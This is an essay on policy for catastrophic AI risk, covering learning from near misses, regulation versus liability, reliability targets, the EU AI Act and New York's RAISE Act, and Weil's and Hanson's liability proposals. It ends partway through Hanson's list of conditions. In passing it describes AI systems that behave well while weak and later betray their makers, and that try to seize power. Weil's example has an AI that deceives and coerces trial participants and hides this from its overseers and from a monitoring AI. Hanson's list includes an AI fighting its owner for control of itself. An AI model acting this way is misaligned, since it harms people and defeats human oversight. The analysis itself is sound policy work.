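If small accidents prevent large ones, preventing the small ones could be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Safety* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a fatal fall. They argue that safety measures may likewise postpone the first serious AI failure until the systems are powerful enough to do far more harm.

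The argument has four premises: a failure will certainly happen; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be; safety measures raise the level of power AI is expected to have at that first failure; and one should not do what one expects to make things worse. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous.

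A simple comparison shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose a safety measure would prevent a small accident that kills h people, and that a later catastrophe would kill H. Let s be the chance that people's response to the small accident would avert the catastrophe, and a the chance that the safety measure would avert it. The expected number of deaths is:

without the measure: h + (1 − s)H

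with the measure: (1 − a)H

Preventing the small accident saves lives on average if a + h/H is greater than s, where a is the chance that the safety measure averts the catastrophe, s is the chance that the response to the accident averts it, and h and H are the numbers killed by the accident and the catastrophe. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne count an event as a failure if it kills at least 10,000 people. If the accident kills 10,000 and the catastrophe would kill eight billion, h/H is one in 800,000, which is negligible. The result then depends almost entirely on whether the measure or the accident is more likely to avert the catastrophe. If the measure is certain to fail, a is zero, and almost any chance of a useful response favours the accident. If the measure has a 5 per cent chance of averting the catastrophe, the response to the accident needs a better chance than that.

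Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last while damage requires no precision, and that danger will sometimes get ahead even if safety is usually in front. These are stronger reasons to expect some failures over a long period than to think a catastrophe certain. They also apply equally to any ban that a small accident might produce, since fallible people would have to enforce it.

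Others reply that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to minimise. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. The paper accepts this but points out that the example assumes losing the village would do nothing to protect the town.

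Mitigation is a third option. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Many safety measures are more like handles than chalk. A fireproof wall, for example, helps contain a fire no matter how old the building is. The argument is most convincing for measures that mainly let people carry on with something more dangerous.

*AI Survival Stories* describes a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. People could, however, respond to the near miss in 2030 as if the city had been destroyed. The experiments suggest that many would instead take it as proof that the safety technology works, and the airlines' record suggests that they would pay less attention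 to it if no such disaster had happened before. Investigators can try to correct both habits without waiting for a city to be destroyed. In the paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose "accident leveraging", or working to make each accident or near miss more likely to lead to a ban.

The philosopher Vredenburgh objects to any policy of waiting for accidents. A regulator who weakens safety rules in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban uses the victims merely as a means to protect other people. A regulator who weakens them to promote economic growth does not intend the harm and is less blameworthy under some moral theories, but then nobody is aiming for an accident of the right size. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers respect such moral limits, survival through accidents depends largely on luck. Her objection does not apply to learning from accidents that people tried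 to prevent.

### First critical tries

AI researchers disagree about how far lessons from harmless failures will apply to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues that humanity will have only one chance with the first AI systems able to kill everyone. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but says they will have to use those lessons in conditions that no safe test can reproduce. A system that would betray its makers has reason to behave well while it is too weak to succeed. Its good behavior then does not show whether it could be trusted with more power, just as lending someone ten dollars does not show whether he can be trusted with a billion.

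He compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked and collected in the pipes during 11 months in space. Ground tests had not reproduced this. Both were local failures because NASA could build more probes.

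Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replies that people will be able to learn a lot about controlling AI from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive their developers before they are good at it. Carlsmith expects failures short of catastrophe to be informative too, and suggests that developers might catch systems trying to seize power. Yudkowsky's defenders say this misses the point because he never denied that people would learn something, but doubts that they will learn enough.

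The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the catastrophic risk comes from causes that never produce a near miss. In the imaginary trade, suppose that everyone learns a little from each near miss, but that half of the risk comes from such causes. Learning doesn't reduce that half, so the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is 57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if every cause produced near misses. If the share is a tenth, the chance is 47 per cent. Neither side can yet measure this share for AI. Whether near misses have the same causes as catastrophes matters more than how many near misses there are, since people can learn nothing from thousands of harmless failures about a fault that appears only in more capable systems.

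Having one chance does not by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky cites France, which fortified its border with the Maginot Line and had no second attempt after Germany got past it in 1940. But Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded.

Success on a first critical try may also not be enough, because more tries can follow. Even if people learn between tries and steadily reduce the risk, they may do so too slowly. If the risk is one-half on the first try, one-third on the second, one-quarter on the third and so on, the chance of surviving n tries is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero. If the risks are one-quarter, one-ninth, one-sixteenth and so on, the chance of surviving every try stays above one-half.

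### Catastrophe by accumulation

The catastrophe discussed so far is a single event that can also happen on a smaller scale. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls an abrupt catastrophe of this kind decisive and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until an otherwise modest shock causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover. Her examples are harms from AI such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions.

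Such a path includes many small failures, but they may not correct risk-taking as near misses can. Each one looks like a local problem with a local remedy, and no practitioner stands out as the one whose removal would prevent the collapse. Kasirzadeh describes a possible causal path but does not estimate its probability, and societies have recovered from many combinations of troubles before.

Vredenburgh argues that the warnings may not come. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so for years no failure was serious enough to make governments tighten the rules. The system seemed robust until it reached a tipping point. Someone who waited for an accident would have learned of the weakness too late to avoid the crisis.

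After 2008 central banks made more use of stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would survive a severe shock. These tests act as artificial near misses. They can expose a weak bank before a real shock hits, provided that the examiners think of the right shock to test. Vredenburgh would like comparable tests of how well societies would withstand failures of AI, but nobody has yet worked out how to run them.

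She also explains why decision-makers may ignore a danger that builds up in small steps. If each of 1,000 decisions to deploy a system adds an independent 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe, together they create a risk of about 9.5 per cent, yet no single decision looks reckless and each may bring clear benefits. A rule against serious risks would permit every one of these decisions even though it would forbid the whole series, so the outcome depends on whether anyone has the authority to judge them together.

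## Regulation before any harm

An authority that can judge many small decisions together doesn't have to wait for an accident or a near miss. It can forbid a dangerous act and punish whoever commits it, whether or not the act hurts anyone. A driver who speeds past a school gets a fine even if the pavement is empty. Lawyers call such rules ex ante because they apply before any harm. They call penalties for harm already done ex post.

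Penalties for risky acts can be much smaller than penalties for rare accidents, because inspectors can catch the acts more often. Suppose a precaution costs a practitioner $1 million a year, and skipping it raises his yearly chance of an accident from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the careful and careless rates in the imaginary trade. If he is penalized only when an accident happens, the penalty must exceed $1.1 billion to make the precaution worth its cost to him. If inspectors notice the missing precaution one year in four, a fine of just over $4 million is enough, and he is much more likely to be able to pay it.

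Inspectors can also remove careless practitioners when accidents are too rare to remove them. If inspectors closed 10 per cent of careless practices each year and, by mistake, 1 per cent of careful ones, the careless share would fall from 50 to 13 per cent in 20 years, as it did when accidents were frequent. Where a failure would be global, a careless practitioner could still cause one before inspectors closed his practice. Requiring a permit before he starts avoids this delay.

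Regulating before any harm is difficult because somebody has to decide in advance which acts are dangerous. Inspectors find only the problems they look for, so they miss any that nobody has thought of, whereas an accident would show that something was wrong.

### Regulation compared with liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell bases the choice between safety rules and liability on four considerations: whether the people creating the risk know more about it than the authorities do, whether they could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

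An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into mathematics. Let x be the money a practitioner spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm it would do. Society wants him to choose the x that minimises the total cost of care and accidents:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability he considers only what he expects to pay himself. If y is the value of his assets and q is the chance that someone sues him after an accident, he minimises:

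x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the practitioner's assets. He takes too little care whenever he might escape a suit or could not pay in full. A regulator avoids both problems by prescribing the level of care directly. But in the model the regulator does not know how much harm each practitioner could do, so the regulator has to set one standard for everyone, based on the average harm.

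Shavell gives an example in which practitioners could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best uniform rule makes each of them spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for those who could do less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the others. Whether liability would do better depends on how well it works:

| Practitioner's assets | Chance of a suit | Better on its own | Best standard if regulators and courts both act |
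|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Regulators can set a low minimum standard when liability works fairly well, because the threat of a lawsuit makes most practitioners take more precautions than the standard requires. If liability works badly, the standard itself has to require every precaution that practitioners should take.

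In the extreme case of a global failure, no court would be left to hear a suit, so q is zero, and a practitioner who thinks only of damages spends nothing on care. Even if a court survived, a company worth $1 trillion could pay only $125 for each person on Earth. Regulators therefore cannot set a lenient minimum standard of care for such a trade and rely on fear of damages for the catastrophe itself to make practitioners exceed it.

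The best argument for liability is usually that the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does. Shavell asks how much an authority could know about the chance that a particular tree in his back yard will fall on his neighbour's garage. A global failure would do the same harm whoever caused it, so a regulator need not guess how the harm, h, varies from one party to another. The regulator still knows less than practitioners do about their equipment and methods. But practitioners may underestimate a danger that the authorities understand better, which makes the case for regulation in the model even stronger. For some technologies neither side understands the danger well, though a regulator can at least collect reports of near misses from everyone.

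Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, at least in theory, because courts act only after harm, whereas inspectors also have to check practitioners who would never have hurt anybody. Shavell returned to this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, from National Academies Press, concludes that lawsuits suit very improbable events better because making and enforcing rules takes so much time and money. That is reasonable for local events, but in a global one the courts save money only because they never act. In the trade where any failure kills everyone, making the 50 careless practitioners careful would cut the yearly risk from 5.4 to 1.0 per cent and prevent about 350 million expected deaths a year, which would justify paying for many inspectors. Wildavsky stressed a more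 serious concern than their salaries, which is that rules block or delay useful things.

### Five in a million

Making everyone as careful as the careful practitioners would not make this trade safe. If all 100 had a yearly failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would still be 18 per cent. To keep it under 1 per cent, each practitioner's yearly rate p has to satisfy:

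1 − (1 − p)^2,000 < 0.01

p < 0.000005

The exponent is the number of practitioner-years, which is 2,000 for 100 practitioners over 20 years. Each practitioner may therefore run a yearly risk of at most about five in a million, a twentieth of the careful rate.

Regulators of nuclear power accept a much higher figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation, the same as the careful rate in the imaginary trade. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this benchmark would have an 18 per cent chance of damaging a core within 20 years. People may accept that risk because such an accident is local and the containment building may keep most of the radioactive material inside, but the same risk would be intolerable if a damaged core killed everyone.

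No regulator could confirm a failure rate of five in a million per practitioner-year from records. The rule of three requires about 600,000 practitioner-years without a failure, which 100 practitioners would take 6,000 years to accumulate, and even then the regulator would know only their average rate.

### What regulators use instead

Aviation engineers work to a target of about the same size. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance sets at about one failure in a billion flight hours. For a practitioner who operates continuously, a five-in-a-million chance of failure each year is equivalent to one failure in about 1.75 billion hours.

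According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), a critical aircraft subsystem may need to average at least a billion hours between failures. Testing alone cannot show that a design meets this target. A single test system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, and three times as long for engineers to be 95 per cent confident that the design meets the target. Running many systems at once would shorten the test, but not enough to make it practical.

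Engineers test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system. They start from a disaster, such as the loss of all cooling water, and work backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Backup equipment makes the calculated risk very small. If a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and an identical backup fails independently of it, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million.

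The result depends heavily on the assumption that the pump and its backup fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood or a maintenance error. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure. At Three Mile Island, backup valves that should have let cold water through were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned the operators.

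Staged permits let a practitioner start with a small or weak version of an activity and expand it only if each stage goes well. Drug companies must test a medicine on a few people before they test it on thousands, and nuclear operators bring a new reactor to full power in steps. Starting small limits the harm while people know least about the risks. But a stage can reveal only dangers that already exist at that scale, and a short stage reveals only common ones. A thousand hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 333 hours.

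A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to write it and convince the regulator, so the burden of proof falls on the people who know most about the system. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it reassures people. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, and the official inquiry found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

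### Downer's argument

The sociologist John Downer doubts that any of these methods can establish the reliability that regulators claim. His 2024 book *Rational Accidents* argues that even the most rigorous assessment may contain undetectable errors, because tests and models never reproduce the world exactly. Engineers must judge which differences between a test and real use matter, and no test can show whether they judged correctly. This uncertainty seldom does much harm in ordinary engineering, but each extra nine of reliability, from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent for example, requires engineers to understand events ten times as rare.

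The Boeing 737 fuselage that failed on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988 illustrates the problem. As Downer recounts, its designers divided the metal skin into ten-inch-square panels separated by straps to stop cracks from spreading. A tear was supposed to open a single panel like a flap and let the air out safely, and the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. But corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened the skin in a way the designers had not foreseen, and an 18-foot strip tore off in flight. A flight attendant died.

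Jetliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict, which seems to contradict Downer, but he attributes their reliability to experience with failures rather than to the calculations. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he writes that manufacturers calculated and measured whatever they could, then removed the remaining errors by studying crashes and close calls for decades. They also changed their designs slowly, often giving up attractive new materials and technologies, so that lessons from old aircraft still applied to new ones.

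Testing engineers' predictions against operating records takes an enormous amount of experience. A fleet of 10,000 similar aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates a billion hours in about 33 years. A hundred practitioners operating day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate as many. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied for their records ever to provide such a test.

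If he is right, aviation is a poor model for an industry in which one failure would be global. Aviation regulators could demand extreme reliability before the next crash because earlier crashes had shown engineers what to fix. Each of those crashes killed a limited number of people, so flying could continue while engineers applied the lessons.

A regulator can know that a precaution reduces a risk without knowing that the risk is below five in a million. This is a better answer than the reasonable one engineers give, that they need methods that work rather than philosophical certainty. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and replies that this is no help when a system has to work practically always. But Downer himself accepts that rules and inspections should catch some errors. His example is the panel that blew out of an Alaska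 Airlines jet in January 2024, where the preliminary evidence was that somebody had left out the bolts. He also thinks that other trades, such as the operation of reactor control rooms, could make more use of near misses. A regulator can require practitioners to report near misses and to change their designs only in small steps.

Regulation before any harm is justified, but people often place more confidence in its risk calculations than they should. Rules can remove known dangers, and the calculations behind them help to find a system's weakest part. Neither can show that the total risk is small enough when the design is new and a single failure would be catastrophic. A regulator who needs that assurance must either find a reason why a failure cannot spread or refuse permission.

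### Practitioners outside the rule

Even a perfect rule protects people only from those who have to obey it. Suppose that a regulator holds 90 of the 100 practitioners to the careful rate, while ten careless ones escape. The expected number of catastrophes in 20 years is:

20 × (90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.001) = 0.38

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32 per cent, and the ten outsiders create more than half of the danger. Stricter rules for the other 90 help less than one might hope:

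| Practitioners under the rule | Their yearly risk | Careless practitioners outside it | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 in a million | 10 | 32% |
| 90 | 5 in a million | 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 100 in a million | None | 18% |
| 99 | 5 in a million | 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 5 in a million | None | 1% |

Bringing the last ten up to the ordinary careful standard reduces the risk slightly more than making the other 90 twenty times safer. When everyone else in a trade meets the strictest standard, a single careless outsider roughly triples the risk.

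A rule is most burdensome for practitioners who would otherwise skip its precautions, so they have the strongest reason to move to a country without it. Their activity may also grow faster there. If the activity of the ten outsiders, and the danger with it, grew by 5 per cent a year, the risk in the table's top row would rise from 32 to 40 per cent. A country that tightens its rules when others do not could therefore end up in more danger than before, although many practitioners will stay to keep access to its customers, skilled workers or suppliers.

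A regulator may also have rules that cover everyone but do little to enforce them. Firms have a large stake in a rule that applies to them, while each person it protects has a small one, so firms lobby harder. Regulators also depend on firms for information and may hope to work for them later. When these influences lead a regulator to serve the firms it oversees, economists call it regulatory capture. Shavell mentions pressure from interest groups as one reason actual rules differ from those his model recommends.

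Regulatory capture is particularly hard to notice when failures are rare, because the head of a captured agency can retire with the same clean safety record as the head of a good one.

### Two laws on artificial intelligence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate developers of the most powerful AI models before any harm occurs. The European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

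New York sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer above it with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, register with the state, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Most incidents of that size would be local, so the reports could help developers and officials learn before anything worse happened.

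Both laws penalise companies for what they do or fail to do, even if no harm results. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to submit a required report or makes a false statement, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The European law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Neither law sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

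A company cannot escape either law by moving its head office. The European rules apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's law covers models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in New York. Neither law covers a company or government that does none of this in either place. The European law also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

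The RAISE Act also shows how slowly rules can arrive. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and approved the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. The year and a half between the act's passage and its start date is quick for legislation, but AI developers release several generations of models in that time. In the imaginary trade where half of the practitioners are careless and any failure is global, the same delay would mean an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe before the rule took effect. A threshold set in computing operations can also become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

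### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom considered what complete coverage would require in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesised that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the three features of this condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes. States also have no reliable mechanism for solving problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

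Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody knew beforehand that a bomb would be so hard to build. If a million people could each cause a global failure, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to stay below about one in two billion to keep the 20-year risk under 1 per cent. Fines and permits could not achieve that, because fines do not deter someone who is willing to die.

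Bostrom argues that civilisation would need worldwide surveillance that could detect and stop a dangerous act as it happened to protect itself against a technology like this, and effective global governance to protect itself against dangerous states. Readers disagree about how far he recommends either. He says the strength of the case depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and he discusses the danger of tyranny.

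Critics answer that a government with such powers might not use them to prevent catastrophes. Governments fail to do many simpler things that would benefit the public, and nearly all pay farm subsidies that economists have long considered wasteful. Vaccines and protective equipment might control an engineered disease without anyone watching the whole population. Defenders of Bostrom reply that protection has to work everywhere, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. They add that strong surveillance might be temporary and limited to particular activities.

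A world authority's failure would also be global. If the authority became a permanent tyranny, no other state would be left to resist it or show a better way. In the coverage example, bringing the last ten practitioners under the rule cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1.9 to 1.0 per cent. If a permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction, an authority created to do this would be worth having only if its yearly chance of becoming one were below about 0.9 per cent. Nobody can establish that chance from records either, because no world government has ever existed.

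Nielsen regards the hypothesis as an open question and contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technologies capable of making extinction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear. He also warns that people might not recognise a dangerous technology in time to regulate it. As an example, he imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first person to learn enough chemistry to start a fire could burn the whole surface.

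Regulators can sometimes restrict a dangerous activity without monitoring everyone who might attempt it, if the activity requires something scarce. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor said that a crude nuclear bomb required about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Governments can control the plutonium, though not the hardware stores, and Nielsen considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium. The European and New York laws similarly rely on scarcity when they count computing operations, since few organisations can afford as many as the laws specify. This kind of control works only until somebody finds a substitute for the scarce ingredient or a cheap way to produce it.

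## Liability for harms too large to pay

Liability can make a firm careful if the firm can pay for any harm it causes. Suppose a firm has assets of $10 billion, and its yearly chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent if it is careless and 0.01 per cent if it is careful. Suppose first that an accident would do $5 billion of damage. Care then prevents $4.5 million of expected harm a year (0.09 per cent of $5 billion). If the firm has to pay for all the damage, care saves it the same amount, so it has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost to society, without a regulator telling it which ones those are.

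Now suppose that an accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The firm can lose only the $10 billion it has, so care is worth much less to the firm than to everyone else:

value of care to society = (0.001 − 0.0001) × $1 trillion = $900 million a year

value of care to the firm = (0.001 − 0.0001) × $10 billion = $9 million a year

The firm will therefore turn down any precaution that costs between $9 million and $900 million a year, although society would gain from it.

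A party that cannot pay everything it owes is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party may also take part in dangerous activities too often. Even if the firm in the example is careful, it creates $100 million of expected harm a year and expects to pay only $1 million of it. It would continue an activity that earned it $50 million a year, at a loss to society.

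Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If he insured himself fully, 70 per cent of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. For the firm with $10 billion, the share would be 99 per cent.

The problem is slightly less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the law requires pays nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive to take that care. In the example, the most the firm would spend on care rises from $9 million to $10 million a year, still far below $900 million.

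All these figures hold only if a court survives to collect the $10 billion, and no court would survive a global failure. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it also requires a working court.

### Hazardous work in small firms

Firms can make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. If a company with $100 billion runs a hazardous plant that could do $1 trillion of harm, taking care is worth $90 million a year to the company. If it moves the plant into a separate firm worth $100 million, and courts cannot make the parent pay, taking care is worth only $90,000 a year.

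In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found signs that American companies had done something similar. They studied diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard, a delay that gives employers time to reorganize before anyone sues. They attributed a rise of about 20 per cent in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to attempts to avoid liability. Small firms entered fastest in the industries where workers were most often exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found that companies facing such claims were more likely to split up their production, while small firms produced more.

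Small firms might have gained market share even if no large company had moved its hazardous work. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, point out that a firm with few assets leaves victims to bear part of the cost of its accidents, so it can undercut a richer competitor that would have to pay in full. In their basic model, where size brings no savings in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive once the law makes firms liable. In that model, liability itself gives careless firms the kind of growth advantage that rare accidents fail to remove.

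Evidence from oil shipping is mixed. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, and some shippers prepared to put each tanker into its own company. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, though much of that rise may have come before the act. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that the oil industry contracted out less work after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 increased its liability. A contractor with few assets takes less care, and the resulting claims can cost the company that hired it more than the company saves by contracting out.

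*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) gives clearer evidence that protection from liability reduces care. After a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent compared with those of others, apparently because of lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production. Factories pollute routinely, though, so the effect on rare accidents could be larger or smaller.

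Limited assets can in theory also make care cheaper for a firm, as Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, because the money it spends on precautions would be lost anyway if an accident bankrupted it. Suppose a firm has $8 million, an accident would do $10 million of damage, and a precaution would cut the probability of an accident from 60 to 50 per cent. The precaution is worth $1 million to society. Without it, the firm has a 40 per cent chance of keeping $8 million, or $3.2 million on average. If the firm spends $1.6 million on the precaution, it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping $6.4 million, which is also $3.2 million on average. The firm would therefore pay up to $1.6 million, more than the precaution is worth to society.

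Van 't Veld and colleagues object that sensible owners would pay themselves any spare money as dividends rather than leave it in such a firm for victims to take. Each dollar spent on care would then cost the owners a full dollar. Whichever side is right, the effect is negligible when accidents are rare. In the trillion-dollar example, it raises the value of care to the firm by about $900 a year, on top of $9 million.

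### Weil's proposal

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they could try to charge for the risk beforehand. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would be strictly liable for the smaller harm and would also owe punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophic risk it had taken.

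His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug seriously harms 100 participants, who sue. Each has suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average:

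0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The developer would therefore pay for risking a catastrophe that did not happen, while the developer still existed and had the money.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts would struggle to decide what reasonable care means in such a technical field. A negligence rule would also reward only established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions. In the trillion-dollar example, the stronger incentive under negligence added only $1 million a year to the value of care, so developers would lose little incentive to take care without it.

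Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability as a supplement to regulation, worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil replies that strict liability, if courts apply it properly, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. He concedes that AI may bring benefits its developers cannot charge for, but thinks governments should subsidize those benefits instead of letting developers impose risks on others.

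### Courts and juries

American law would have to change before a court could make such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove when an AI system misbehaves. Weil argues that the requirement has little to do with deterrence and that state courts have the power to drop it.

The constitutional right to due process is a harder obstacle, because it limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. The ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the 100 participants would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion.

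Precedents are mixed on whether punitive damages can reflect harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly everyone a global catastrophe would kill would be outside the case, so a legislature might have more success with a separate penalty payable to the state.

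Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges, because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build. When he wrote in August 2024, courts or legislatures still had to make these changes. New York's RAISE Act does not charge developers for risk, and its highest fine is less than 1/600 of the punitive damages in Weil's example.

Even if the law allowed such damages, a jury would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. The developer would owe $200 million if the jurors put the chance at 0.02 per cent and $20 billion if they put it at 2 per cent. Experts could disagree by that much, and the experiments on near misses suggest that jurors' estimates would depend heavily on how the lawyers described what had happened.

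Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult to make but answers that every policy against catastrophic risk involves one, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen how a particular system failed. That helps the jury, but the jury also needs a more exact estimate. A regulator can require a cheap precaution based on a rough estimate, but damages are proportional to the estimate, so a tenfold error makes them ten times too high or too low.

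The economist Robin Hanson suggested a formula that would spare juries this estimate. *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks that for every such catastrophe there would probably be many near misses, in which a system tried to deceive its owners or resist them and failed. He would hold owners strictly liable for these, require them to carry insurance and set the damages as follows:

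D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is the number of the following conditions, from zero to eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
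- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

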